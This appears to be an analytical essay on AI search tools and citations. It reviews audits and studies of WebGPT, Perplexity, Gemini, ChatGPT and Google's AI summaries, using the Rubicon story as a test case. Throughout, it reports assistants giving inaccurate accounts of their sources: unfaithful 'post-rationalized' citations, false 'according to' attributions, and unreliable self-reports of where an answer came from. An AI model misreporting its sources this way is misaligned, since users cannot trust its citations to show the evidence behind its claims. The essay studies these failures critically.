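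The best version of WebGPT gave true answers to 75% of the questions, and 54% of its answers were both true and informative. Lin and colleagues had measured 58% and 21%, respectively, for GPT-3 with its most truthful prompt. Unlike GPT-3, WebGPT gave more answers that were both true and informative as model size increased.

Nakano and colleagues concluded that WebGPT repeated fewer popular errors, and suggested that this was because it preferred reliable sources. But besides retrieving documents, WebGPT had learned from about 6,000 examples of people browsing, and a second model picked the best of 64 attempts at each answer. In their comparison, people graded WebGPT while software graded GPT-3. The results therefore show that the whole system was more truthful, but not how much of the gain came from the documents.

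WebGPT could also find support for a misconception. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would make it succeed, it relied on an unreliable source and answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true. It also usually accepted the assumptions in a question, so a user who asked why the crossing began the civil war would probably have received an explanation with references.

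In the available comparison of newer models, Liu and colleagues gave four models the top ten Google results for each question in the two-option version of the test. Accuracy ranged from 80.9% to 84.9%. They report no scores without the search results, so the figures don't show whether the results helped or misled the models.

One remedy tested was to tell the model when its first answer conflicted with some of the pages and ask it to answer again. This raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points, but in one case it made the answer worse. Asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, the model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are. After considering several pages that repeated the popular claim that chewing it is illegal, the model switched to that wrong answer.

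Saeed and Razniewski compared whole articles from LLMpedia and Grokipedia on 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia subjects. Elon Musk's company xAI keeps Grokipedia's method secret, but Saeed and Razniewski suspect that Grokipedia, unlike LLMpedia, retrieves and rewrites text from Wikipedia, partly because the wording is so similar. On a measure of shared vocabulary that runs from 0 to 1, Grokipedia scored 0.493 against Wikipedia and LLMpedia scored 0.256.

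| | LLMpedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that Wikipedia supported | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| Claims that Wikipedia contradicted | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Claims that Wikipedia could not settle | 13.3% | 19.1% |
| Claims that other approved websites supported | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| Average length in words | 2,016 | 7,376 |

Surprisingly, the articles closer to Wikipedia in wording had less support from it. Saeed and Razniewski call this a "retrieval trap", in which text resembles a good source without being as accurate. But this is weak evidence against retrieval, because nobody outside xAI knows how much Grokipedia retrieves, and the two encyclopedias use different models. Grokipedia's articles are also more than three times as long, which leaves more room for details that Wikipedia omits.

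A fair test on the Rubicon would ask one model each of the five questions without documents, with ordinary web search, and with the best passage already in the prompt. It would also count popular answers separately from other wrong ones. If the model named Hortensius only when the prompt included Plutarch's account, the search would be at fault. If it still gave the popular version with that account in the prompt, better search would not be enough.

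## Whether requiring citations brings out the precise answer

AI assistants that search the web usually link their sentences to pages, and a user can also ask for sources in the prompt. Asking for citations could improve an answer by pushing the model towards better evidence. It could also leave the answer as it was but make it easier to check. To judge either benefit, we need to ask four questions about a citation:

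1. Does the cited page exist?
2. Does it support the sentence?
3. Did the model rely on it?
4. Is the page itself right?

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about AI and health misinformation, separates the first two questions in the same way and adds another, whether the source is adequate for the user's purpose. It warns that a list of citations often answers only the first question, and sometimes does so unreliably.

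Suppose a model writes that Caesar crossed the Rubicon on 10 January 49 BC and links to Lillo Redonet's article for National Geographic's history magazine. The article exists and gives that date, and the model may well have copied it from there. The citation passes the first three tests, but the answer is still the popular version, which gives a more definite date than the evidence supports.

A precise answer can also come with a bad citation. A model might remember from its training that Hortensius went ahead to Ariminum, then link to a page that never mentions him. Citations and answers therefore need separate scores.

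### Audits of AI search tools

In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could identify the source of a text. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes the test. The researchers took excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers, and asked eight tools for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, which made 1,600 queries. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

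The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. In 200 queries, Grok 3 produced 154 links that led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer.

The researchers ran each query only once, and finding the source of an excerpt is a different task from finding evidence for an answer. Still, a model would need much the same skill to trace the line about the die back to Plutarch. Some tools linked to copies of articles on sites such as Yahoo News instead of the originals. A retelling of Plutarch may leave out the Greek, which is a problem that copies with the original wording don't have.

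*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a larger audit of whether sources supported what assistants wrote. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published the report and ran the audit with the BBC. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of four assistants. They rated 2,709 responses for accuracy, sourcing, context and other qualities. The table shows the percentage of responses with significant problems.

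| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 |
| Gemini | 76 | 72 |

Overall, 45% of responses had a significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20%. Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, and the other three assistants averaged 18%. The sourcing category also includes responses with no sources, so 31% is not the rate of false citations.

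Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. In 54% of its responses, Gemini made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to verify, such as writing "according to" a broadcaster but linking to a different organisation or giving no link. The EBU suggests that the request may have caused this. The audit had no matching questions without the request, so it can't show whether asking for sources made the answers more or less accurate.

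Two of the errors would be especially damaging in history. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, but wrote that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. By the same reasoning, Cicero's silence about the Rubicon would be evidence that Caesar never crossed it. Gemini, asked by a Dutch broadcaster whether Türkiye is in the EU, answered that such a widely known fact did not need a specific link. A model could easily leave "alea iacta est" unsourced for the same reason, although the popular version most needs a source.

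These assistants have probably improved since then. Between the BBC's first audit, published in February 2025, and the EBU study, the share of responses to the BBC with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. But *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that SourceCheckup, an audit of medical answers, found that answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the model used retrieval.

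### Whether the model relied on the page

A model can write an answer from memory and then cite a page that agrees with it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. By their definition, a citation is faithful only if the page supports the statement and influenced the model to make it. If a model can answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that confirms it, a reader can't tell whether the model used the page.

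An earlier study tested for post-rationalization by copying a few words from a model's answer into a different passage and running the model again. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated this test with smaller models and added a control. Each model first answered a question from five retrieved passages, with one citation per sentence. They then took four words from a sentence in the answer, added them to the end of a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, and checked whether the citation moved to that passage.

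In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

Wallat and colleagues report that models post-rationalized up to 57% of citations. Khan and Bhuyan found that their starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had lower rates of 9.1% to 14.8% on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and 2.9% on questions about other web pages. The two studies used different models, and Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that contained the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan object that those words reappeared in 60–74% of answers even when nothing was planted, because the model had chosen them the first time.

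They also tested three versions of the same model that other developers had trained to search by rewarding correct final answers. None cited clearly more faithfully, and one did slightly worse. The experiment could reliably detect a difference of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

The planting test shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a source, but it can't show where the answer came from. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the article and only then chosen its citation by matching words. Even so, *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that if models generally cite by such shallow matching, their citations give only "an illusion of verifiability". This kind of matching would also favour the popular version of the Rubicon story, because a model that answers "10 January" from memory can easily find a page that contains those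 words.

A user could instead ask the model whether its answer came from the page. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied how four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answer that question. Each model read a one-sentence document and answered a simple question, such as what the capital of France is. The researchers then altered the model's cache, the stored results of processing the earlier text, before asking about the source.

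Removing or replacing the document in the cache never changed the models' answers about their source. The researchers then copied in the cached results for the question and answer from another run that had the same wording but a different document. In every eligible case, the model now named the source it would have named in that other run. The models' answers about their source therefore depended on traces of earlier processing rather than a second reading of the document.

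The models' reports of their sources can still be inaccurate. When a document said that the capital of France was Paris, the models named it as their source, though they also answered "Paris" when the document was irrelevant. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that the trace might record that supporting evidence was available, that the model used it, or both. Readers can check whether a page supports an answer by opening it or asking for the exact sentence.

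### Citations added afterwards and answers built from quotations

Whether a citation requirement can change an answer depends partly on when the system chooses its sources. In some systems described by Wallat and colleagues, the model finishes the answer before a separate step looks for pages to support it. If the model has written "10 January", that step can find a page with the date but can't correct it. The citation requirement could improve the answer only if the system then rewrote or removed unsupported sentences.

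Other systems put the documents in the input first, then have the model write the answer and its citations together. The documents can then influence the answer, but the planting tests show that a citation doesn't guarantee that they did.

A stricter system first selects quotations and then tells the model to answer only from them. This approach is the most likely to change the content of the answer, because the model has to use what the quotations contain. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* sets up a comparison of all three approaches on hospital notes: citing while answering, adding citations afterwards, and answering from a given set of cited sentences. The same comparison would work well on the Rubicon questions.

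Requiring quotations would probably help most with Caesar's words, because a model that has to quote Plutarch can't easily give the Latin saying instead. The benefit for Ariminum is smaller, because Plutarch does not say when the advance party arrived. The model would have to infer that Hortensius already held the town, or quote a modern historian who says so. For the date, the result depends on which page the model quotes, and a quotation from Lillo Redonet would produce "10 January" again.

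The rule could even make the answer about *The Civil War* worse. Caesar never writes in the book that he is leaving the Rubicon unnamed, so a model that relies on the book has nothing to quote in support of "no". But it could quote many other sources for the claim that he crossed the river. A citation rule for historical questions therefore needs to let a model report that it searched a text and did not find something.

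### How an invented hippo acquired sources

A page that supports an answer may itself be wrong, and its error may have come from a language model. zswitten (2025) describes how this happened with a 9,000-pound hippo called Gustav. In June 2023 an employee of Anthropic, which develops Claude, made a slide for a tutorial on writing prompts. The slide showed how a model asked for the heaviest hippo of all time might invent an answer, in this case Gustav, and how permission to say "I don't know" could prevent this.

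In August, zswitten searched the web and found no record of Gustav or of any hippo known to be the heaviest ever. Around Thanksgiving, someone objected that the example was out of date because the hippo was real, citing a page on the website American Oceans. Archived copies showed that the page was only a few months old. It also contradicted itself further down by giving the record to a hippo named Bertie.

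A blog post had also adapted the slides, but its author had rerun the prompt and got the name Humphrey. zswitten concludes that someone probably copied the blog post and gave it to a language model, which presented the example as fact. This reconstruction, based on the dates and the similar wording, is plausible.

Search tools then repeated the error. Amazon's Alexa cited American Oceans. For a few months, Google's answer was a hippo called Hubert, and it cited Anthropic's guide to prompting, which by then used Hubert as the new invented name in its example. That citation would pass a crude check, since the guide existed and contained the name, but anyone who read the guide would have seen that it presented the answer as a mistake.

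By May 2025 Google's AI summary no longer gave a name, but it still described a record-holding hippo that had lived in Germany, as the fictional Gustav had. Claude Opus 4 answered correctly all five times it was asked without search. In this case, a model's memory was more reliable than a search tool with citations.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found a similar case in December 2024. Google's summary described a film called *Encanto 2*, which did not exist, and linked to a wiki where fans post their own story ideas.

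The popular version of the Rubicon story is far older than the web and did not start as a model's mistake. But the Gustav example shows how quickly one error can appear to have several independent sources. A reader comparing the pages might have thought they disagreed about whether the record-holder was Gustav, Humphrey or Hubert, when all three names came from the same exercise.

### Prompts that ask for better evidence

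Asking for the earliest source can get past a chain of copies. The question "Which ancient author gives the day of the crossing?" should lead to the answer that none does. A request for the earliest account of Caesar's remark should lead to Plutarch or Suetonius instead of a modern magazine.

The earliest source is sometimes the wrong one, though. Caesar's book is the oldest surviving narrative of the march to Ariminum, but a model that used only that book would leave out Hortensius.

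Asking who says what avoids this problem because it keeps the accounts separate. A good answer about Caesar's words would attribute each version to its author. But the model may attribute the right statement to the wrong author, as DeepSeek did when it credited Plutarch with "alea iacta est". None of the audits above tests whether either request improves accuracy, so the case for both is theoretical.

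A third approach comes from Mike Caulfield, who developed SIFT (stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, trace claims), a method hundreds of universities have adopted for checking online claims. His *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)* proposes a version for people who get their information from AI. The user gives the model the claim, asks about the evidence, requests better sources, and then opens the links to check them.

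The second step is a follow-up question such as "What is the evidence for and against this claim?" In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, Caulfield uses it on a social media post blaming the company Bowlero for the decline of bowling leagues. His first prompt is the post itself, which gives the model context. When he left out the post and asked only whether Bowlero was bad for league play, the answer read more like advice on where to go bowling.

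Caulfield reports more than a thousand tests of prompts in Google's AI Mode, graded by a program he built. He found that almost any neutral follow-up improved the answers, and that a question about evidence was the most useful kind for his teaching. He gives no scores, so readers can't judge how much the answers improved or how well the program graded them. He says he lacks the resources to test the revised SIFT in classrooms. Google paid for some of the earlier work that the revised SIFT builds on.

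Willison describes one of Caulfield's examples, a photograph wrongly said to show a woman called Shirley Slade. Google's AI Mode usually recognised the mistake but sometimes repeated it. After a wrong answer, Caulfield asked for the evidence for and against the photo being real. The reply started out neutral but concluded that the photo was fake. That is encouraging, but AI Mode was usually right, so it might also have given the right answer if he had asked the original question again.

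Part of the benefit could also come from having more text before the final answer. Gekhman and colleagues found that even a repeated "Let me think." improved factual recall. A fair test of Caulfield's prompt would compare it with a follow-up of equal length that did not mention evidence, and with a second attempt at the original question.

A neutral question seems better than a challenge. CXM's *Questioning AI Rarely Improves Its Answers, Study Finds* describes TELUS Digital's tests of four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 200 maths and reasoning questions. The models did not reliably move towards the right answer when users asked "Are you sure?" or said "You are wrong." The tests did not include a request for evidence on both sides, so they support only half of Caulfield's advice.

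Liu and colleagues provide the closest controlled evidence for the other half. Their models became slightly more accurate after being told that some pages conflicted with their first answer and trying again.

An advantage of Caulfield's prompt in the Rubicon case is that the user does not need to know the precise answer. After reading that the war began with the crossing, someone could ask "What is the evidence for and against that?" without having heard of Hortensius or Badian. Asking the same question about 10 January invites the model to explain how historians inferred the date. The prompt would be less useful for a claim that no historian doubts, such as that Caesar crossed the border at all, because asking for evidence against it could encourage the model to exaggerate weak objections.

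### What readers gain

A citation can be valuable even if it doesn't improve the answer. If an assistant says that Caesar spoke Greek and cites the passage in Plutarch, a reader can check the claim in a minute. If it names Hortensius and cites Plutarch, the reader can also see how much of the answer is inference, which they couldn't tell from an answer without a source.

This benefit depends on specific, accessible citations. For the question about *The Civil War*, "book 1, chapters 7 and 8" is much more helpful than a link to a general article about Caesar. In the EBU study, one Perplexity response listed 19 web addresses but referred to only three in its text, and others linked to pages behind paywalls. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that look thorough but don't support the claims.

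Readers also have to do the checking, and *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that they start only after the assistant has given them a convenient answer. Many may see no need to check. In a BBC survey cited in the EBU report, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Links could strengthen that trust even if readers don't open them.

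Checking the links also exposes false statements better than omissions. Willison writes that readers of reports by OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that draws on many web pages, can use the references to catch most inventions but not to notice a crucial detail that the search never found. A reader who opens Lillo Redonet's article will find 10 January, as the assistant reported. To learn that the date is an inference, the reader has to open a second source or ask the assistant how the date is known.
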